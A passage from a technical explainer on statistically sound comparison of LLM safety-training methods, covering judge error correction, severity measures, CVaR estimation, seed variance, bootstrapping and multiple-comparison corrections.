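| Safer model, with 90% specificity | 4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 12.8% |

In the first two rows, the models are ranked correctly, but the less safe model no longer appears to have twice as many violations. In the last row, the safer model appears worse. The ranking reverses once the judge flags more than about 8.1% of the safer model's safe responses.

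If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the difference between the observed rates is:

> observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · true difference

The factor in brackets is Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses it to measure judge quality. Here J is 0.75, so a true difference of 4 points appears as 3. Because J is never above 1, a judge with the same error rates on both models can't exaggerate the difference between them, apart from sampling noise. If a judge shows a much larger gap than careful human labels do, its error rates probably differ between the models.

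The XSTest results in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* are an example. The table gives the share of 450 responses that each judge counted as correct. A response is correct if it answers a safe question or refuses an unsafe one.

| Judge | Safe RLHF's responses | CS-RLHF's responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 88.9% | 92.4% | 3.6 points |
| CS-RLHF's cost model | 91.6% | 96.4% | 4.9 points |
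| Safe RLHF's cost model | 7.1% | 30.4% | 23.3 points |

The gap between the two models was more than six times as large when Safe RLHF's cost model judged the responses as when human reviewers did. The cost model rejected most correct responses from both models, but it accepted far more of CS-RLHF's.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between their violation rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are 76% and 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. They also cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response but rarely made that mistake with other models. They therefore recommend reporting judge errors separately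 for each system.

Safety training could easily create such differences. One method may teach a model to refuse in a single sentence, while another teaches it to explain the danger and suggest an alternative. The longer refusals contain more alarming words, so a judge that reacts to those words will wrongly flag more of the second model's responses as violations.

### What language-model graders miss about severity

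In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), Microsoft researchers studied how harm changes between a prompt and its response. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts and graded each prompt and response as safe, low, medium or high for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, without content filters.

The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Most of the 36% were safe responses to safe prompts. Among the 854 harmful prompts, 89.3% led to a less severe response, 9.7% to an equally severe one and 0.9% to a more severe one. Eighteen of the less severe responses were still harmful. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity level, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

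Hu and colleagues then had GPT-5 grade the same text, using Microsoft's public definitions. Each prompt or response required four decisions, one per category.

| GPT-5 as grader | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that people labelled harmful | 17.1% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Sensitivity | 91.7% | 47.9% |
| Share of harmful flags that were correct | 82.0% | 23.1% |

GPT-5 was more accurate on responses than on prompts but missed more than half of the harmful responses. High accuracy means little here because harm is so rare that labelling every response safe would have been 97.1% accurate. GPT-5's specificity was similar for prompts (about 96%) and responses (95%), so the low share of correct flags on responses comes more from rare harm and missed violations than from extra false alarms. Together, these errors made harmful content look about twice as common as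 it was, at 6.1% of decisions instead of 2.9%.

The kind of error also depended on the content. About half of the false alarms concerned violence, while sexual content accounted for more misses than any other category. Of the 76 misses, 63 involved educational or explanatory framing. Many false alarms came from safe text that only mentioned something related to harm. Adding examples from the human-labelled data to the grader's instructions did not solve the problem. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide when comparing two safety methods that leave different kinds of harm behind.

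The errors are especially serious for tail measures. People graded seven responses as high severity. With the original instructions, neither GPT-5 nor DeepSeek-V3.1 gave any of them that grade. With added examples, some runs gave it to one of the seven, but no run gave it to the other six, which were all sexual content. GPT-5 labelled about 111 responses as medium violence, but people agreed with only nine of those labels. An evaluator who calculated CVaR from GPT-5's grades would mostly average the wrong responses.

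A yes-or-no judge loses severity altogether. If an unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one 0, then:

> CVaR(α) = the smaller of 1 and (violation rate)/(1 − α)

The severity of harmful responses affects CVaR but not the violation rate. In Hu and colleagues' human labels, 95 responses were low severity, 39 medium and 7 high, for a violation rate of 11.3%. If these grades score 1, 2 and 3 points, CVaR at 0.9 is 1.42. It would be 1 if all 141 harmful responses were low and 3 if all were high. With yes-or-no labels, it would be 1 in all three cases.

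The CS-RLHF paper acknowledges the same limitation in its classifier. The classifier's score measures how likely a response is to be unsafe, not how harmful it would be, so an obvious insult can score higher than a subtly worded recipe for poison. Absolute labels give the zero point a clear meaning, but a tail measure also requires severity grades.

Those grades don't measure how much worse high is than medium, and scoring low, medium and high as 1, 10 and 100 would give a different CVaR. Evaluators can avoid choosing points by reporting the share of responses at or above each grade. In this study, 11.3% were at least low, 3.7% at least medium and 0.6% high. If one model has a lower share than another at every grade, the choice of points can't change their ranking, a condition called stochastic dominance.

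### Correcting the rates with human labels

If an evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the earlier formula recovers the true rate:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978, to language-model judges. If the observed violation rate is 8% and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the corrected rate is 0.03/0.75, or 4%.

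Correcting for judge errors can make a comparison worse if the evaluator measures those errors on only one model. In the example where specificity falls to 90% on the safer model, that model's observed violation rate is 12.8%. Correcting it with the other model's specificity of 95% gives 10.4%, compared with 8% for the less safe model, so the less safe model's apparent advantage grows from 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points. With the right specificity, the safer model's corrected rate is 4%.

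Fiedler found a more extreme case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers.

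A more stable method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

> true rate ≈ human rate on the labelled sample + w · (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight w depends on how closely the judge's flags match the human labels. If people find violations in 4.4% of 500 labelled responses, and the judge flags 8.6% of those but 8.0% of the full set, the labelled sample probably had a slightly higher violation rate than the full set. With the judge from the example, the best w is about 0.39, giving an estimate of 4.2%. If the judge is useless, w approaches zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. In Fiedler's biology test, the PPI++ estimate had the right direction but was still too high, putting Gemma's lead at about 14 or 15 points.

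The judge saves less human labeling than you might expect from its accuracy. For the safer model in this example, 500 human labels plus any number of judge verdicts are about as informative as 700 human labels alone.

The labelled sample has to include responses from both finished models, because training can change which mistakes the judge makes. It also has to include both responses that the judge flagged and responses that it passed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* evaluates 1,000 responses from each model but reports human verdicts only for those that its cost model passed. The cost model flagged 214 of Safe RLHF's responses and passed 72 that people called unsafe. For CS-RLHF, it flagged 102 and passed 56 that people called unsafe. Without human verdicts on the flagged responses, the true violation rate could be anywhere from 7.2% to 28.6% for Safe RLHF and from 5.6% to 15.8% for CS-RLHF. These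 ranges overlap, so it isn't clear which model had fewer violations.

Sampling the two groups separately makes better use of human time. Suppose the judge flags 800 of a model's 10,000 responses, and people label 250 flagged responses and 250 passed ones. They find 100 violations in the first group and two in the second. The estimated violation rate is:

> 0.08 · (100/250) + 0.92 · (2/250) = 3.9%

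The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 500 responses chosen at random. The evaluator must weight each group by its share of all responses, as in this calculation. Otherwise, the estimated violation rate would be about 20%, from 102 violations among 500 labels.

The people labelling the responses should not know which model wrote each one or what the judge decided. If they expect the new method to be safer, they may label its borderline responses as safe, and the correction would then carry their bias into the final rates. Evaluators can mix the two models' responses in random order and remove any names. Labellers may still recognise a model by its style of refusal, so they also need a written definition of a violation.

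Human labels contain errors too. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of safety judgements. Hu and colleagues had two people independently label 571 of their 1,250 pairs, resolved the disagreements with two more reviewers, and used the resulting guidance to label the remaining pairs. If labellers still disagree often after this process, a difference of one or two percentage points between models' violation rates may depend on who did the labelling.

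For a tail measure, the same people should grade severity as well as safety. Checking only the responses the judge ranks most severe would correct its false alarms but miss cases like the six high-severity sexual responses that both graders underrated in every run. The human sample should therefore cover every grade the judge gives, including safe.

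## Design of a fair comparison

Even with accurate judgements, a comparison is unfair if one method had better data, more tuning or a looser limit. Most of the published comparisons changed at least one of these along with the safety objective. Suppose a team wants to avoid this when comparing two methods, so it trains a small open model with a limit on either its mean cost or its CVaR at 0.9.

### Decisions before training

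Before running the comparison, the team writes down its question, which is whether the CVaR limit leads to fewer violations than the mean limit at equal helpfulness. It also chooses one main safety measure in advance, so that it can't later pick whichever measure suits the result. This is the violation rate on new prompts, scored by a judge that neither method trained against and corrected for that judge's errors. Using CVaR or the mean as the main measure would tend to favor the method trained on it. A team that cares mainly about severe harm could instead measure the share of severe responses, but it would need many more prompts.

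The team then sets the smallest loss of helpfulness that matters, say 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. Without this margin, a small, noisy test could make two models look equally helpful because it found no clear difference. If the 95% interval for the change in helpfulness runs from −0.7 to +0.3, the test rules out a loss of 1 point. An interval from −2.4 to +1.6 is inconclusive because it includes losses larger than 1 point.

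*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance. It also uses a null test, which compares two sets of responses from the same model. The true difference is zero, so a procedure that often reports a difference is faulty, perhaps in its error bars.

### One recipe with two objectives

Both methods can run on the same code. Leaving out the drift penalty, which is the same for both, the training scores for a response are:

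> limit on the mean: R − λ · C
>
> limit on CVaR at α: R − λ · max(C − s, 0)/(1 − α)

The second score comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, where s is a running estimate of the cost at which the tail begins. At α = 0, the tail includes every response and s lies at or below the lowest cost. The penalty then becomes λ · (C − s), which differs from the first penalty only by a constant. An optimiser such as RLOO, which compares responses to the same prompt, cancels that constant. The team can therefore switch between the methods by changing α from 0 to 0.9.

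Everything else stays the same: the starting checkpoint, prompts, fixed reward and cost models, optimiser, drift penalty, and number of responses and updates. Increasing the batch size only for the CVaR runs, to get more tail responses, would give them more compute.

The two methods should get equal tuning effort, but they may need different settings. At α = 0.9, the risk-averse method gives a response 5 points above s a penalty of 50λ and one below s no penalty, so a step size for λ that suits the mean limit may be far too large for this method. The team can give each method 12 trials over the same range of learning rates and step sizes, and choose between the trials by the same rule. It should also measure each finished model's KL divergence from the reference model, because models trained with the same drift penalty can still drift by different amounts.

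The team then trains each method at five limits with five seeds, for a total of 50 runs. It uses validation prompts to choose limits and stopping points, and keeps all versions of a request in the same split so that no test prompt is a paraphrase of a training prompt. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that more training can reduce over-refusal while increasing harmful compliance, so stopping one method earlier than the other could create a difference that is mistaken for an effect of the objective.

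The team chooses a limit by its average result over all five seeds, then tests all five models. Keeping only the safest seed would exaggerate safety. If violation rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the safest of five is on average about 1.2 percentage points below the mean. The team runs the test prompts once, after making these choices.

### Matching the finished models

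Suppose the risk-averse model has a violation rate of 4% and a helpfulness score of 46, while the baseline has 6% and 50. The risk-averse model is safer but less helpful, and a stricter limit might have done the same to the baseline. The rest of the sweep shows whether it would:

| Model | Helpfulness | Violation rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, loose limit | 50 | 6% | −8 |
| Baseline, medium limit | 48 | 5% | −10 |
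| Baseline, strict limit | 46 | 4% | −12 |
| Risk-averse | 46 | 4% | −10 |

The strict baseline also has a violation rate of 4% at a helpfulness of 46, so the risk-averse objective has no advantage on these two measures. If the strict baseline had a violation rate of 5% at the same helpfulness, the risk-averse objective would have prevented one violation per 100 responses without reducing helpfulness.

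Matching on helpfulness tests whether an objective makes a model safer at the same level of helpfulness, which is the team's question. Matching on violations tests how much helpfulness a model loses in reaching a required level of safety, which suits a developer with a fixed safety standard. In the table, both methods pair the risk-averse model with the strict baseline, and the two models tie.

Matching on mean cost pairs the risk-averse model with the medium baseline. The risk-averse model has a violation rate of 4%, against 5% for the baseline, but is 2 points less helpful. This match tests whether the risk-averse objective changed the shape of the cost distribution instead of just lowering every cost. Here it did, but a stricter limit on mean cost could achieve the same violation rate and helpfulness.

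The CVaR version of RAD may be a real example. It had fewer violations than Safe RLHF but did worse on reward. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained Safe RLHF at only one limit, so they had no stricter baseline to match with the CVaR version.

As with RSA and SACPO, methods need to be matched on results even when their settings are equal. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gave several methods the same limit, a 2% chance of exceeding a cost budget, in simulated control tasks. On a task with a four-legged robot, the paper's own method ended at 0.2%, while two methods with CVaR limits ended at 3.8% and 4.8%. The tasks did not involve language models, but a shared limit can produce unequal safety wherever training is noisy or a limit is conservative.

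A sweep will rarely include a baseline with exactly the helpfulness needed for the comparison, but the team can interpolate between the two nearest baselines. If one has a violation rate of 3.5% at a helpfulness of 45 and the other has 4.7% at 47, the estimate at 46 is 4.1%. A system that answered each prompt with one of the two models, chosen at random with equal probability, would have these average values. Averaging can underestimate CVaR, because the CVaR of such a mixture is at least the average of the two models' CVaRs and often higher, so the team should calculate it from the mixed responses.

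### A paired analysis of two checkpoints

Suppose the team tests one model from each method on the same 1,000 prompts, with one response to each:

| | Second model violates | Second model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| First model violates | 20 | 30 |
| First model is safe | 15 | 935 |

The violation rates are 5.0% and 3.5%, a difference of 1.5 points. Both models violate on the same 20 prompts, so those prompts don't contribute to the difference. It comes from the 45 prompts on which only one model violates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a general formula for paired scores, which for yes-or-no results becomes:

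> standard error = √([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n)

With b = 30, c = 15 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.67 points and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 points. Treating the results as two independent samples gives a standard error of 0.90 points and an interval from about −0.3 to 3.3, which includes zero. Pairing increases precision because some prompts are risky for both models. Here the gain is the same as from using 1.8 times as many prompts.

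Sampling several responses per prompt can further reduce the smallest difference the comparison can detect. The team averages each model's violations on a prompt and then takes the difference between the two averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical pairs of models, pairing alone lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4.

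The calculation for the 1,000 prompts assumes that they are unrelated. Suppose instead that they are 200 requests in five wordings each, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.2 within each request. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) · 0.2 = 1.8, and the interval widens to about −0.3 to 3.3, which cancels the whole benefit of pairing. A clustered standard error, which treats each request as one unit, corrects for this, as does a bootstrap that resamples whole requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes the second approach and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

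The team should estimate the number of prompts before the test. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% level, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula that simplifies to:

> n = 7.85 · (variance of the paired differences)/d²

With the variance from this example, about 0.045, detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes about 1,560 prompts, and detecting 1 point takes about 3,500. A test with 1,000 prompts would detect a true difference of 1.5 points only about 61% of the time.

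### From two checkpoints to two methods

The interval from 0.2 to 2.8 supports a claim about two particular models, which is enough for a developer choosing between them. It doesn't show that the second method is better, because either method could have produced a safer or less safe model with another seed.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models five times each on the same data with the same settings, but with different random seeds. The largest gap was for Llama-3.2-1B, which complied with between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Random sampling of the responses probably explains part of this gap, but sampling alone would typically produce a gap of less than 5 percentage points across five runs. The models were trained on ordinary instructions, so the effect may be larger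 or smaller for safety training.

*Safety for Whom?* compares two seeds for each of three safety recipes on Qwen3-8B. Across 12 training stages, the seeds differed by at most 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests and at most 8 points in over-refusal on XSTest. A team may therefore need more seeds to compare helpfulness than to compare violations.

Generating new responses from the same trained model can't reveal how much results vary between training runs. *SHARD* (2026) resampled five responses per prompt from a fixed model because retraining every model was too expensive, and acknowledges that this does not replace retraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says one seed can be enough for a result such as processing speed, where repeated measurements limit the error, but not for a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026),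 changing only the seed produced variation about twice as large as the usual error bar.

For S seeds per method and n shared prompts, a rough formula is:

> variance of the difference ≈ (seed variance of method A + seed variance of method B)/S + (variance of the paired differences)/n

Suppose the seed standard deviation is 1 point for each method, and the paired differences vary as in the example above:

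| Seeds per method | Prompts | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.56 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.43 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.92 points |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.56 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely helps when each method has only one seed. With five seeds and 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.5 points is still uncertain, but with ten seeds and 4,000 prompts it becomes clear. Averaging over seeds also removes some randomness in the responses, so the last two figures are slightly too high. In practice, a team with one seed per method couldn't estimate the seed variance.

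The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The MultiBERTs*, handles both sources of variation without this formula. With five seeds per method, it works as follows:

1. Draw five seeds with replacement from the first method's five, so that some may appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the second method.
2. Draw 1,000 prompts with replacement, or whole groups of related prompts, and use the same draw for every model.
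3. Average each method's violation rate over the drawn seeds and prompts, and take the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an older language model, using 25 seeds for each and a test covering 60 occupations. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, which is weak evidence of any difference. Retraining many times but testing on the same small set of prompts can therefore produce false confidence too.

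Two runs form a pair only if they share something random, such as a starting model. Giving them the same seed number is not enough. Sellam and colleagues pair runs that start from the same pretrained checkpoint. If the team trained five different starting models and applied both objectives to each, it could draw the same starting models for both methods in step 1.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few seeds. With three, one resample in nine contains the same seed three times, and the bootstrap captures on average only two-thirds of the variance between seeds. *SD-Search* (2026), which used five seeds for a search task, calls even that "a modest sample under RL training variance". The team should therefore publish every seed's result. If the baseline is a single downloaded checkpoint, Sellam and colleagues recommend treating it as fixed and reporting where it falls in the new method's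 distribution.

An average over seeds can also hide failures to meet the limit. In one of Tangri and Calliess's simulated tasks, a method with a CVaR limit had an average violation rate of 2.0%, right at the target, but only 53% of its 30 seeds met the target.

### Errors in CVaR estimates

CVaR estimates are noisy because they average only the tail, and a test with 1,000 responses has just 100 in the worst 10% and ten in the worst 1%. Tangri and Calliess show that, under certain assumptions, the relative variance of the average excess over the tail's threshold is proportional to:

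> 1/(share of responses in the tail · number of responses)

Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% therefore takes about ten times as many responses for the same relative precision.

For normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error from 1,000 independent responses is 0.32 for the mean, 0.61 for CVaR at 0.9 and 1.45 for CVaR at 0.99. These errors can be larger for real costs. If one of the 10 highest-cost responses scores 100 instead of 10, CVaR at 0.9 rises by 0.9 and CVaR at 0.99 rises by 9.

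Because of this sensitivity, error bounds for CVaR need assumptions that bounds for VaR do not. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) proves its VaR bounds without restricting the tail, but its CVaR bounds assume that extreme costs quickly become rare. For heavier tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) uses an estimator that leaves out costs above a cut-off. This makes the estimate more stable, but in a safety test it can remove the disasters that CVaR is meant to measure. A severity scale with a maximum also avoids heavy tails, and it makes the limit on costs explicit.

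Estimating the tail from the mean and standard deviation is unreliable. When Tangri and Calliess tried this by assuming a normal distribution, their estimate of the chance of a violation was about two million times too low in one task.

A bootstrap gives an interval for CVaR without assuming a particular distribution. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) describes a simple version that repeatedly draws as many costs as in the original sample, with replacement, and recalculates the threshold and CVaR each time. For a 95% interval, the printed formula puts the upper end at the 47.5th percentile of the results, but it should be the 97.5th. The paper also averages all costs at or above the threshold, so the team should use the exact definition of CVaR instead when costs are tied.

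To compare methods, the team combines this with the Multi-Bootstrap. It resamples seeds and prompts as before, keeps all responses to a prompt together, calculates each model's CVaR, averages over seeds and takes the difference between methods. Pooling the seeds first would measure something different. If four models always have a cost of −5 and a fifth always has a cost of +5, their average CVaR is −3, but their pooled CVaR at 0.9 is +5 because the worst 10% of responses all come from the fifth model.

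Bootstrap resamples can't contain a kind of harm that is missing from the original sample. Even if a disaster occurs once in a sample of 1,000 responses, about 37% of the resamples will not include it.

### Many versions and many measures

The RAD experiment compared seven versions with one Safe RLHF setting. If all seven were equal to the baseline and the tests were independent, there would be a 30% chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level. With four measures for each version, the chance would be 76%.

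The simplest way to keep the comparison fair is to choose one risk-averse version on the validation prompts and use only that version in the main comparison on the test prompts. The baseline should get as many trials as all seven risk-averse versions combined, because each version gives the risk-averse method another chance to find good settings.

If the team wants to make claims about all seven, it can use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next smallest with 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Suppose the three smallest are 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03. The first passes because it is below 0.05/7 (about 0.0071), but the second fails because it is above 0.05/6 (about 0.0083), so only one version counts as different. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those the team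 reports, and would count two versions as different here if the other four p-values were large. It suits exploratory work whose findings will be tested again.

Either correction must cover every comparison the team made. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs all pairwise comparisons and corrects across the full set, so a user can't correct for only the few that look interesting. Another option is to start with a single test of whether any of the models differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis this way and shows that, with two models, the test gives the same result as a paired t-test.

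### What to report

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Plan | The question, main safety measure, helpfulness margin and number of test prompts, with the date when the team fixed them |
| Training | The starting checkpoint, data, reward and cost models, optimiser and drift penalty |
| Tuning | The settings tried, number of trials and computing time for each method |
| Sweep | Helpfulness, violation rate, mean cost and KL divergence for every limit and seed, including failed runs |
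| Matching | The quantity matched, and how close the match was on validation and test prompts |
| Main result | The difference in violation rates, with a 95% interval that covers both seeds and prompts |
| Sample | The number of seeds, prompts, groups of related prompts and responses per prompt |
| Severe harm | The share of responses at or above each severity grade, and CVaR with its interval and the number of responses in the tail |
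| Helpfulness | The difference on all prompts with its interval, and over-refusal for each type of request |
| Judge | Sensitivity and specificity on each method's responses |
| Other tests | Every version and measure tested, with corrected p-values |

The team also needs to set a rule for mixed results before it sees any. It can claim that the risk-averse objective is better if, at matched helpfulness, the interval for the violation rate shows a reduction, the interval for helpfulness rules out a loss of 1 point, and the interval for severe harm rules out an increase larger than a margin set in advance.

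If violations clearly fall but severe harm clearly rises, neither method wins, and the team should report the trade-off. If only a secondary measure such as CVaR improves, the team has a reason to run a new experiment with that as the main measure. If an interval is too wide to settle one of the conditions, the result on that condition is inconclusive. For example, the risk-averse model might have 40 violations in 1,000 responses against the baseline's 60, but four severe violations against the baseline's one. Chance could easily produce that difference in severe violations, so the team could report fewer violations overall but could not yet call the model safer.
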